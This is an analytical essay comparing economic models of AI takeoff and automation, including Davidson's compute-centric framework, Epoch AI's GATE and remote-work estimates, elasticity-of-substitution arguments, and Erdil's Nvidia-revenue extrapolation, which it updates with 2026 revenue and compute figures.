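Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the repair. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their procedures to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The drop-in standard is stricter because the AI must work without the employer redesigning anything.

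The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to workers, so 20% of their work is worth roughly $10 trillion and 1% is worth $0.5 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $105 billion a year in October 2026, about a fifth of the value of that 1%. Their revenue understates what AI could readily do, since many potential customers haven't adopted it yet and those who have presumably pay less than the work is worth. But it suggests that automation is still far below 20%.

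Davidson next estimates how much training compute each level requires. His best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP for AI that can do every cognitive task and 10³² FLOP, four orders of magnitude less, for AI that can do 20% of them. Both figures are in effective compute, measured against 2020 algorithms.

The evidence for the size of this gap is thin, and he considers anything from one to eight OOMs plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five OOMs. A comparison with human brain size suggests about two OOMs. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. He extrapolates "heroically" that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, and a model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, or two OOMs. The gap could also exceed five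 OOMs if the hardest tasks require training on problems that take months instead of seconds.

The time needed to cross the gap depends on how fast the largest training run grows:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If people invest more but get no help from AI, Davidson expects growth of about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, slowing to about 0.4 once companies can no longer devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. At an average of 0.5, four OOMs take eight years. When he models investment more carefully and includes some extra bottlenecks, the crossing takes about 12 years.

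Help from AI shortens this to about five. At each step, the simulation converts the size of the largest training run into the share of tasks AI can do, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms. If AI does half the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and the amount of research at least doubles. Faster research makes the next training run larger, which lets AI do more tasks. Economic growth also pays for more chips. Davidson assumes that investment will surge once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, because companies and governments will notice how much AI is worth. He also assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so AI might be able to do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in general.

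He ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median takeoff lasted about three years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The share of tasks automated rises continuously in these simulations, but progress becomes very fast near the end. Ten years before full automation, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years in the median case. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, about every ten weeks.

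### More tasks, or more workers on each task

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has a similar feedback loop but distinguishes two ways automation can grow. The extensive margin is the share of tasks that AI can do. The intensive margin is the number of digital workers on each task.

For the extensive margin, Epoch AI assumes that extra training compute automates no more tasks until the total passes a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks AI can automate, until it reaches 100%. If going from 0 to 100% took five tenfold increases, for example, each would add 20 points.

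For the intensive margin, Epoch AI calculates the number of digital workers in the usual way, dividing available compute by the compute needed per worker, but does so separately for each task. The compute needed to match one person rises exponentially with the task's difficulty, so chips that could supply a million workers for an easy task might supply only a thousand for a hard one.

A model can also make up for too little training by running longer on a task, up to a limit. Suppose that running 100 times as long is as good as ten times as much training. If a task requires ten times more training than the largest model has had, AI can already do it, but each digital worker costs 100 times the minimum. That cost falls as training runs grow. Even a single task may therefore have no clear arrival day, because the price of using AI for it can start higher than anyone would pay and take a few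 years to fall to a level most employers would accept.

Epoch AI solves the model for an imaginary planner who invests to give people the best possible lifetime consumption. In the model, AI automates most tasks within two decades, even with cautious assumptions about research. Meanwhile, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year, and the gains arrive over roughly a decade. Epoch AI assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, but acknowledges that in practice it would probably need robots and other equipment.

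### How the dates moved

The dates below are for AI that could do, or readily automate, essentially all cognitive work.

| Model and inputs | Date |
|---|---|
| Davidson's best guess for each input, 2023 | 2044 |
| Davidson's median across simulations, 2023 | 2043 |
| The same, with a median training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP | late 2033 |
| Davidson's model with newer data | late 2020s or early 2030s |
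| GATE with median settings | 2034 |

AI Futures Project, the source of the last two dates, gives 2040 as the original date for Davidson's model, but the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* published with the interactive version gives 2045. The difference may come partly from whether AI is assumed to be able to make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. Davidson says this assumption brings his best guess forward by about five years.

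AI Futures Project attributes the move to the late 2020s or early 2030s to compute and algorithms having improved faster than Davidson expected. He had assumed that algorithms for training AGI became twice as efficient every two and a half years. He called this conservative and noted that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI two to five years closer. Aschenbrenner used a trend of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, which doubles efficiency about every seven months. With equal growth in training compute, the total is one OOM a year, twice the average speed in Davidson's simple calculation. At that rate, a gap of four OOMs would take four years to cross instead of eight, even without help from AI.

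The training requirement matters even more. Lowering its median from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP moves the median date almost ten years earlier and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Nobody can measure this requirement directly. Both models derive it from comparisons with the human brain, so the similarity between GATE's date and the updated date from Davidson's model is weak evidence that either is right.

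GATE's date also depends on how much the planner invests. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation will take, which can limit early investment and would presumably delay the date. Epoch AI says GATE's results depend on the assumptions a user chooses and are not its own forecasts. It considers the model more useful for studying general patterns than for producing exact numbers.

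### A worked example

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is then:

output = 1 ÷ (average across tasks of 1 ÷ labour on the task)

Output is 1 when every task has one unit of labour. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a fraction *f* of the tasks, 1 ÷ labour is practically zero for those tasks, so only the remaining 1 − *f* add to the average.

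If people move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) units of labour. The average becomes (1 − *f*) × (1 − *f*), and output is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)². If people can't move, each remaining task keeps its one unit of labour, and output is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

| Share of tasks that AI does | Output if people move | Output if people cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
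| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 75% | 16 | 4 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |

*GATE* includes both extremes as settings, with free movement as the default. Davidson also assumes that people move. His best guess for the elasticity is slightly higher, about 0.67, which raises the exponent from 2 to 3. Automating half of the tasks could then multiply output by up to 8, and automating 90% by up to 1,000.

Now suppose that AI takes over another tenth of all tasks every year and people move freely to the tasks that remain. Output reaches 4 times its starting level after five years, 25 times after eight and 100 times after nine. The pace of automation is constant, but annual growth rises from 23% in the first year to 300% in the ninth, because each new tenth is a larger fraction of what people still do.

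In a forecast with a single drop-in date, nothing happens for ten years, and then a worker that can do every task arrives and output leaps, as in Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom". If the share of automated tasks rises gradually instead, someone who planned for year ten would be right that most of the growth comes late, but would be unprepared for the first five years, when output quadruples and half of the workforce has to change tasks.

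### Limited compute, capital and adoption

Unlimited AI labour is probably the least realistic assumption in the example. Suppose AI labour equals *A* times the human workforce, and *A* is large enough that people are more useful on the tasks AI can't do. Output is then:

output = 1 ÷ [*f*² ÷ *A* + (1 − *f*)²]

When AI can do 90% of tasks, an AI workforce 81 times the size of the human workforce raises output to 50, only half the maximum in the table.

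With a smaller AI workforce, the share of tasks it can do may hardly matter. Li and Bye's highest estimate for the most capable models was 700 million AI workers, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers. If the example covered only knowledge work, and each AI worker did as much as a person, labour and output would both rise 1.7-fold. AI would need to do only 41% of the tasks to reach that output, so making it capable of the other 59% would not raise output further without more chips.

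Davidson expects chips to be much less of a constraint. He calculates that if training the first AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the world will be able to run about ten trillion copies by the time it is trained. If training takes far less compute, AGI will arrive while the world has fewer chips, so there will be fewer copies. He notes that below 10²⁸ FLOP, there may be too few to speed up research much.

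The example also leaves out machines and buildings. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs without any additional capital would raise world output about sixfold, while hardware research could go about 100 times as fast. GATE lets capital grow through investment but makes rapid growth more expensive. If labour had an exponent of 0.6 in GATE's production function and capital stayed fixed, a hundredfold increase in effective labour would raise output only about 16-fold.

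In the example, everyone adopts AI for a task as soon as it can do it. Davidson's model also leaves out delays in deploying AI and in moving people to new jobs. Because of these delays, he expects AI's effect on the economy to grow more slowly than its abilities, though he thinks much of the effect could come suddenly once AI is superhuman.

### Bottleneck and accessory work

Every task in the example limits total output. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the remaining 10% keep output from rising above 100, however much AI labour is available. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that some work may not limit growth in this way. He calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in the amount of that work or its value. His examples of possible bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science.

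Restrepo calls other work "accessory" in his July 2025 draft and "supplementary" in the October version. Output can keep growing while the amount of this work stays the same and its price stays within bounds. He suggests literature, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples. He expects the boundary between the two kinds of work to depend on what people want in the future.

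Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work, including physical work with the help of machines, and that computing power will keep growing. He shows that the economy then automates all bottleneck work but may leave some accessory work to people. AI could do this work too, but the chips would be more valuable elsewhere. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing power if technology doesn't otherwise improve, and faster if AI also does scientific research. Wages don't keep up, because employers won't pay people more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work.

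Two economies in which AI does 90% of tasks could have very different prospects. Growth can continue indefinitely if people are left with only accessory work, but not if they still have to produce the energy or deliver the goods. A drop-in remote worker could leave people with those jobs, because it could take over work that people can do from home, such as design and customer support, while energy production and delivery require a good deal of physical work.

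### When a single date is close enough

A single date works reasonably well when automating 100% of tasks takes only slightly more effective compute than automating 20%. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a gap of one OOM takes a year to cross, and it makes little difference which end a forecaster dates. Crossing a gap of eight OOMs would take eight years, which is long enough for people to train for a new career and for AI to automate that career too.

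The best argument for a narrow gap is that automating part of a job is inconvenient. If a company has to reorganize a department to use an AI that can do 40% of each job, it may wait for one that can do nearly everything. The first AI worth adopting would then be almost as capable as one that can replace people. Davidson gives some weight to this argument, which resembles the argument that drop-in workers would have a sudden impact.

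AI may be far better than people at some tasks while still far worse at others, so a limited AI could automate a good deal of work. This fits the evidence so far, since companies already spend heavily on models that can't replace a whole employee.

For a given training requirement, a narrow gap makes takeoff faster but AGI later, because weaker AI has less time to speed up research. So a forecaster who expects AI to be of little use before the drop-in worker can't also count on years of help from weaker AI to bring the worker's arrival forward.

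A single date can also hide differences in how AI research and other work are automated. In Davidson's simulations, the share of tasks AI can do rises from 20% to 100% over a median of 4.3 years in software and hardware research, and 2.9 years in the general economy. Research takes longer because AI may start automating it much earlier, and may already do most of it by the time it can do 20% of other work.

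The date when AI becomes able to do a task may not be the date when people stop doing it. Restrepo compares two kinds of transition. If chips are plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, AI takes over each task as soon as it can do it, and employment in that task drops suddenly. If chips are scarce, AI takes over gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computation, and people may keep doing the other tasks long after AI becomes able to do them.

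Li and Bye's estimates suggest that the constraint on automation could shift from agents' abilities, which are probably the main limit now, to the supply of chips. If agents became good enough to do most office jobs, there would be too few chips to run a replacement for every knowledge worker, and the shortage would spread automation over several years.

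## How much the economy grows if only remote work is automated

Task-share models usually end with AI doing everything. But if robots lag behind, AI might take over only the work that people can do through a computer, all of it, and leave people to drive, nurse, cook and build. Epoch AI's essay on remote work estimates that US output would then double in a cautious scenario and grow more than tenfold in the scenario Epoch considers more likely. The two scenarios differ only in the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work.

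### The production function

Epoch AI treats the economy as a combination of two kinds of labour:

Y = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

Y is output, R is the number of remote workers (human or AI), N is the number of non-remote workers, and A is the general level of technology. The share parameter α sets the weight of remote work, and σ is the elasticity, which determines the exponent ρ. The equation has no separate terms for machines, buildings or energy.

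Epoch AI assumes that 34% of work is remote at the start, that AI multiplies remote labour by 100 to 1,000, and that about half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person jobs. Half of 34 is 17, so in-person labour grows from 66 units to 83, or 1.26 times. If today's output and today's amount of each kind of labour all count as 1, the equation becomes:

output = [0.34 × r^ρ + 0.66 × 1.26^ρ]^(1/ρ)

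Here r is the number of times remote labour has multiplied.

### A ceiling in one case and none in the other

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.34/r + 0.66/1.26), where r is the multiple of remote labour. With 100 times the remote labour, the first term in the brackets is only 0.0034 and output is 1.89. With 1,000 times, output is 1.90. Even infinite remote labour would raise output only to 1.91, because the second term depends entirely on people working in person.

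At an elasticity of 10, ρ is 0.9. A hundredfold increase in remote labour makes the first term 21.5, and in-person work adds 0.8. Raising the sum to the power 1.11 gives an output of about 31. Epoch AI's figure for this optimistic case, "more than 10", is therefore conservative. The table also includes two elasticities in between.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the remote labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
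|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 31 | 300 |

Overestimating the number of AI workers tenfold, by expecting 1,000 times the remote labour instead of 100, changes the output estimate by less than 1% in the top row but makes it about ten times too high in the bottom row. In the top row, output depends much more on what the displaced people do. It levels off at 1.5 if none of them find in-person work, 1.9 if half do, and 2.3 if all do.

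Epoch AI illustrates the two cases with farming and textiles. As farming became more productive, people spent a shrinking share of their income on food, and agriculture is now 1–2% of US output. British textiles, by contrast, became a larger part of the economy after mechanization. In the formula, a hundredfold increase in remote labour cuts remote work's share of income from 34% to 0.6% at an elasticity of 0.5, and raises it to 96% at an elasticity of 10.

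If the economy doubled over a decade, it would grow by just over 7% a year, and if it grew tenfold, by more than 25% a year. Either would need tens of billions of digital workers. Epoch AI calculated that running ten billion of them at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each would take about 250 million H100s at maximum efficiency, and thought the world might have that much computing power in the early 2030s.

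Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate was much lower, with the chips shipped through 2027 equivalent to 140 to 700 million full-time workers. If a third of the work done by roughly 160 million American workers is remote, these AI workers would supply 3 to 13 times the country's current remote labour, assuming they all work for American employers and do as much per hour as a person. Output would rise to 1.5–1.8 times its present level at the low elasticity and 1.7–4.9 times at the high one. The elasticity hardly matters at the bottom of these ranges because there are too few AI workers to reach the ceiling.

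### What the pandemic does and doesn't measure

Nobody has long-run data on remote and in-person labour as separate inputs, so Epoch AI used the pandemic as a natural experiment. Around a third of American workers switched to working from home within weeks. Between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, US output fell by about 9%, from an annual rate of $20.9 trillion to $19.1 trillion. Many economists had expected a larger fall. Millions of people also stopped working, which may explain most of the fall, so the switch to remote work may have barely reduced output.

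This was surprising because a common explanation for big cities' productivity is that people work better face to face. If remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work, output should have collapsed. When Epoch AI fitted its equation to US data from 2008 onward, it got an elasticity of 12.9, though it warns that the model isn't robust and nobody should take the exact number seriously.

Epoch AI also gives another possible explanation, that a large share of tasks could always have been done remotely and people went to the office for a small gain in productivity. In that case, the pandemic would be evidence that α is large, but would provide little evidence about σ. Epoch AI argues that this hardly matters, since a larger remote share gives AI more work to take over.

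Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite an estimate that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic. With a 60% share, an elasticity of 0.5 and half of the displaced workers moving, output levels off at about 4.4 times its starting level. This would be an enormous gain, but adding more AI workers would not increase it to thirtyfold.

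A more basic objection is that sending people home doesn't show what would happen if they were replaced. An accountant who worked from her kitchen in April 2020 still did one accountant's work, while lorry drivers and nurses went on working in person. The elasticity in the formula describes how well extra remote work, such as a hundred times as much accounting, could make up for missing in-person workers, such as nurses. The pandemic didn't test this because it only changed where some people worked.

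The evidence looks less favourable where the pandemic did take away in-person work. Kording and Marinescu point to school districts that taught virtually, which did significantly worse. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones uses the supply chains of 2020 as an example of a "weak link", a part of production whose failure holds up everything else. Official output figures may also have missed a decline in quality. Epoch AI itself mentions video medical appointments, which may have been worse than the visits they replaced.

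### Skilled and unskilled workers as a stand-in

Epoch AI based a second estimate on research into how well workers with and without a college education substitute for one another. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put the elasticity of substitution between 1 and 3. It also found that low estimates were more likely to be published, and that the true value might be nearer 4. At 4, a hundredfold increase in remote labour would raise output 26-fold, not much less than at 10.

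But education is only a rough guide to whether work can be done remotely. Kording and Marinescu class surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical work because someone has to be present, although all three require years of study. A call-centre worker may need no degree and never meet a customer. The studies also describe economies in which the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers changed far less than a hundredfold.

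Applying such an elasticity to every possible mix of remote and in-person labour gives implausible results. With no in-person labour and the same amount of remote labour as today, the formula still gives 24% of current output at an elasticity of 4 and 30% at an elasticity of 10. An economy with nobody to grow food, deliver it or repair power lines would not produce that much. Remote and in-person work may replace each other easily at the margin, as when a bank closes a branch and improves its app, but much less easily once the convenient replacements run out.

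Epoch AI took its low estimate of the elasticity of substitution, 0.5, from studies of food and other goods. A starving person can't replace food with a refrigerator, yet people spend more on food as they get richer because they buy better food. Epoch AI considers 0.5 unrealistically pessimistic for remote work, and thinks the economy would probably grow tenfold and could grow a hundredfold. The evidence supports some substitution, but only weakly supports an elasticity of 10 across a thousandfold change.

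### Estimates with a physical bottleneck

Later economic models mostly use elasticities near or below Epoch AI's pessimistic value. Kording and Marinescu divide production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording describes the intelligence sector as work that can be done virtually or remotely, so their division is close to Epoch AI's. They set the elasticity at 0.6. No direct measurement exists, so they borrowed an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence.

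With an elasticity of 0.6, Epoch AI's calculation gives a ceiling on output of about 2.3 times its initial level. In Kording and Marinescu's model, output also levels off however fast AI grows, as long as the physical sector has a fixed amount of labour and machinery. Wages also level off in a simulation where AI capital doubles every six months. If the elasticity is above 1, output has no ceiling, but wages are more likely to fall while AI is taking over the intelligence sector. Investment in machines for the physical sector would raise the ceiling, but Epoch AI's equation can't represent this because it includes only labour.

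*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and no rapid progress in robotics. In its three scenarios, which run to the start of 2030, AI affects only cognitive occupations. These employ 62% of American workers, including many, such as nurses and teachers, who do much of their work in person.

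| Scenario | Share of all labour tasks done with AI | Output above the path without AI | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 32% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy grows very fast for a while despite a low elasticity. At 15.4% a year, output doubles in about five years, growing twice as fast as in Epoch AI's pessimistic decade. Most of that growth comes from AI taking over more tasks and from investment in the capital to do them, and it cannot continue in the same way once AI does all the cognitive work. The elasticity limits how far output can rise, but output gets there sooner if automation is faster.

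In this scenario, the bottleneck is work outside the cognitive occupations, where wages end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI. Cognitive wages end up 11.5% lower, and almost 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed, since switching occupations, such as from software engineer to electrician, takes time. Epoch AI's assumption that half of displaced workers find in-person jobs may therefore be reasonable over a decade but too generous over three or four years.

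Jones gets a much smaller gain from replacing all cognitive labour. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his illustrative calculation that if this labour makes up 50% of the economy's inputs, output rises by only 19%. For any elasticity below 1, if nobody changes jobs, the ceiling is:

maximum output = (share not automated)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ))

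Automating half of inputs raises output by 19% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.2 (0.5^(−0.25) ≈ 1.19), which matches Jones's figure. If the elasticity is 0.5, output doubles. At an elasticity of 0.2, automating Epoch AI's 34% remote share raises output by 11% if no displaced workers move to non-remote work, and by 40% if half of them do.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the value of 0.2, and expects weak links to constrain a more general AI less. This is a fair reply if AI eventually does physical work too, but it is much weaker if only remote work is automated, because the in-person weak links then remain by assumption.

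Jones's best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. People now have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as in the 1970s, but information technology's share of US value added has stayed at roughly 3–4.5% since 1985. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as textiles' did. Unlike the pandemic, computing is a case of one input increasing vastly. The comparison is imperfect because, as Jones notes, a person has to decide what the computer should calculate, whereas an automated remote worker could make many of those decisions itself.

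An elasticity of exactly 1 lies between the two camps. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, uses it for an economy in which AI does the cognitive work and people keep some essential physical work:

output growth = (1 − β) × growth in compute + β × (growth in labour + growth in labour's productivity)

β is the weight of physical work. With Epoch AI's 66%, doubling the remote labour every year would raise output by about 27% a year even if nothing else improved. There is no ceiling, but growth lasts only as long as the supply of AI labour keeps multiplying.

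### Could remote workers remove the bottleneck?

Growth is explosive in the strict sense if its rate keeps rising. Remote labour alone doesn't guarantee this, even at an elasticity of 10, because output then grows roughly in proportion to the number of AI workers. The rate keeps rising only if the extra output leads to ever faster growth in AI labour, or if AI research improves technology or automates in-person work.

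Epoch AI expects such effects and therefore considers even its optimistic scenario conservative in this respect. Jones describes one way this could happen, in which billions of virtual researchers invent better chips and robots, and the robots then take over physical tasks. If the elasticity is low, this is the main way that automating remote work could lead to explosive growth.

How quickly they could do it depends on how much of that research is physical. An AI can write control software for a robot arm, but somebody has to build and test the arm. In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030 in the extreme scenario. They call this a likely lower bound because better ideas don't lead to more automation in the model.

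*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes that feedback and calibrates it to American economic history. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year in all its scenarios, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks past machines had automated. The slow start partly reflects the historical pace of automation, which a sudden supply of capable remote workers could exceed.

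## Epoch-affiliated researchers against short timelines

In April 2025, Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, gave a median estimate of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He noted that most people would call this forecast aggressive, though it was cautious for the AI field. Amodei expected AI to surpass almost all people at almost everything within two or three years, while economists such as William Nordhaus thought it could take more than a century.

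Erdil knew of no trend that would lead to full automation within a few years. He also doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. He expected agents to need at least as much computation as the workers they replace.

### Extending Nvidia's revenue

People who expect AGI soon often reason that AI has come a long way in five years and has little left to go. Erdil objected that they rarely state which trend they are extending. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate, and extrapolating labour's share of the US economy would give a date a century or more away. He preferred to extrapolate revenue, particularly Nvidia's, because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to both AI laboratories and large technology companies.

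He then used wages to estimate the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do at home pay 46% of US wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is roughly a quarter of the world economy, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion if other countries had a similar mix of jobs. Most have a smaller share of remote jobs, so he lowered it to $20 trillion.

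Nvidia's revenue was then around $150 billion a year and had to double about seven times to reach $20 trillion. Erdil calculated that this would take seven to eight years at roughly one doubling a year.

He didn't expect that pace to last. Since early 2023, Nvidia had added about $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter. At that rate, it would take some 250 years to reach the threshold, which he considered far too pessimistic. He settled on a curve in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after adjusting for inflation.

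If the growth rate falls by a fraction *s* with each doubling, every doubling takes 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as long as the one before. Calling that ratio *k*, the total for *n* doublings is:

years = length of first doubling × (kⁿ − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

The table applies this to seven doublings, the first of which takes a year.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| none | 7 |
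| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% (Erdil's choice) | 26 |
| 50% | 127 |

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% was not essential, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. But under the formula, a slowdown of 10% per doubling delays the threshold by less than three years, so his conclusion holds only if the slowdown is substantial.

### The slowdown that has not come

NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending July 26, 2026, including $89 billion from data centres. Total revenue was up 106% from a year earlier, compared with growth of 62% in the quarter to October 2025. On Erdil's curve, the growth rate should have fallen as revenue rose, but it increased. NVIDIA added about $200 billion of annualized revenue over the year to July, compared with $80 billion on the straight line.

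If revenue keeps growing at 106% a year, it will reach $20 trillion at about the start of 2032, slightly earlier than in Erdil's extrapolation without a slowdown. Applying his 30% rule from July 2026 gives a date of about 2041, while applying it from April 2025 gave 2051. Because fifteen months of fast growth moved the date by ten years, the projection is a weak guide to the 2040s, though it gives a fair idea of what a slowdown would have to look like.

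Anthropic has grown much faster than Nvidia. Its quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November 2026 report on the company's securities filing. But growth over the previous quarter fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. This is the only figure here that looks at all like the slowdown Erdil had in mind. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, which is far from a dotcom bust, though a single company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals.

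The threshold matters as much as the growth rate. Erdil's calculation treats remote work as automated when spending on Nvidia's chips equals the total wages of remote workers. If an AI did a $60,000 job for $6,000, the whole $20 trillion of remote work would bring in only $2 trillion. Spending on the chips would reach that in late 2028 at Nvidia's present growth rate, or in mid-2029 with Erdil's 30% slowdown. The higher threshold could be right if employers responded to cheap labour by buying ten times as much of it. Nobody knows how they would respond, and the choice of threshold moves the date on Erdil's curve by about 12 years.

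One reply to the essay applied the lower threshold to AI companies' revenue, which was then about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $2 trillion in a little over four years, or late 2029. The reply gave only about a 30% chance that growth would continue at that pace for that long. Revenue has kept to that pace so far. Tripling every year from $20 billion in April 2025 gives $104 billion by October 2026, and by Stewart's figures Anthropic and OpenAI alone were earning $105 billion.

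When Sharmake reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter raised the more basic objection that Nvidia's revenue is a poor measure of automation because it counts the resources that go into AI, not what AI produces. A company could buy a billion dollars' worth of chips and automate nothing. The commenter also asked for hard evidence that recent AI had automated any labour, and thought it reckless to extend a trend without explaining why it should continue. Another participant attributed the trend to chipmakers switching from other customers to AI companies. Because they can do this only once, the participant expected the trend to end between about 2027 and 2033, after which AGI would become less likely in the near term if it had not already arrived.

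### Has revenue per chip stayed flat?

Erdil supported his case with the AI industry's annual revenue per chip. In early 2025 the industry was probably earning a few tens of billions of dollars a year, and the world had a few million H100 equivalents, which works out to about $10,000 per chip. One H100 performs very roughly as much computation as a human brain, and $10,000 is close to the world's economic output per person. Revenue per chip had not grown since the release of ChatGPT, although models had improved dramatically. Erdil concluded that AI was not yet far more productive than people for a given amount of computation, and said that a fall in revenue per chip by 2030 wouldn't surprise him.

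OpenAI still fits this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and finds that computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's stock grew at that rate, it had about 3.6 million by October 2026. Its annualized revenue of $40 billion would then be about $11,000 per H100 equivalent.

Anthropic is an exception. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending grows about fourfold a year. Its revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so each dollar of compute brought in about $1.70, up from about 55 cents a year earlier. Revenue per chip will have risen by less, since a dollar buys more computing every year. Newer chips can also run more agents for the same amount of arithmetic, which may explain some of the gain.

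Erdil's claim could still be true worldwide. Dividing the two companies' $105 billion by the 17.1 million H100 equivalents in Stanford HAI's count gives about $6,100 per H100 equivalent, and the number of chips has grown since that count. But this figure leaves out the AI revenue of Google, Microsoft and all other companies, so it can't show that revenue per chip fell either.

Even a flat ratio would be weak evidence about what AI can do. A chip that rents for $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year. If several companies can rent similar chips and run similar models, none of them can charge much more than that for long, and customers keep the rest of the benefit. Revenue per chip would then stay near the rental price even if the models became ten times as useful.

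### Computation for the hardest tasks

Erdil expected AI's advantage over people in speed and cost to shrink as it takes on harder work, whereas many forecasts assume that AI will quickly become far faster and cheaper than people at any job it can do. He relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find hard, such as long division, are easy for machines, while things people do without thinking are hard for them. Evolution never optimized the brain for arithmetic, and computers are billions of times faster at it. They are about a thousand times faster at translation, but in early 2025 they were less than ten times faster at online research of the kind OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. Erdil expected that AI doing the last remote tasks to be automated would use at least as much computation as the people it replaced.

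He therefore looked for the date when the world's AI chips would match the computing power of all human brains, using the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equivalent to four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years, roughly ten times the total for humanity.

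But automating remote work would take much less computing power than matching ten times humanity's brains. The world has about a billion knowledge workers, and matching their brains would take 10²⁴ FLOP per second, 250 times what Nvidia's chips could do at the end of 2024. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, it will reach that level in late 2030 and match the brains of everyone alive at the end of 2032. Like the revenue extrapolation, this argument leads to the 2040s only if spending on chips slows considerably. The two arguments are not really independent, since Nvidia's revenue comes largely from selling those chips.

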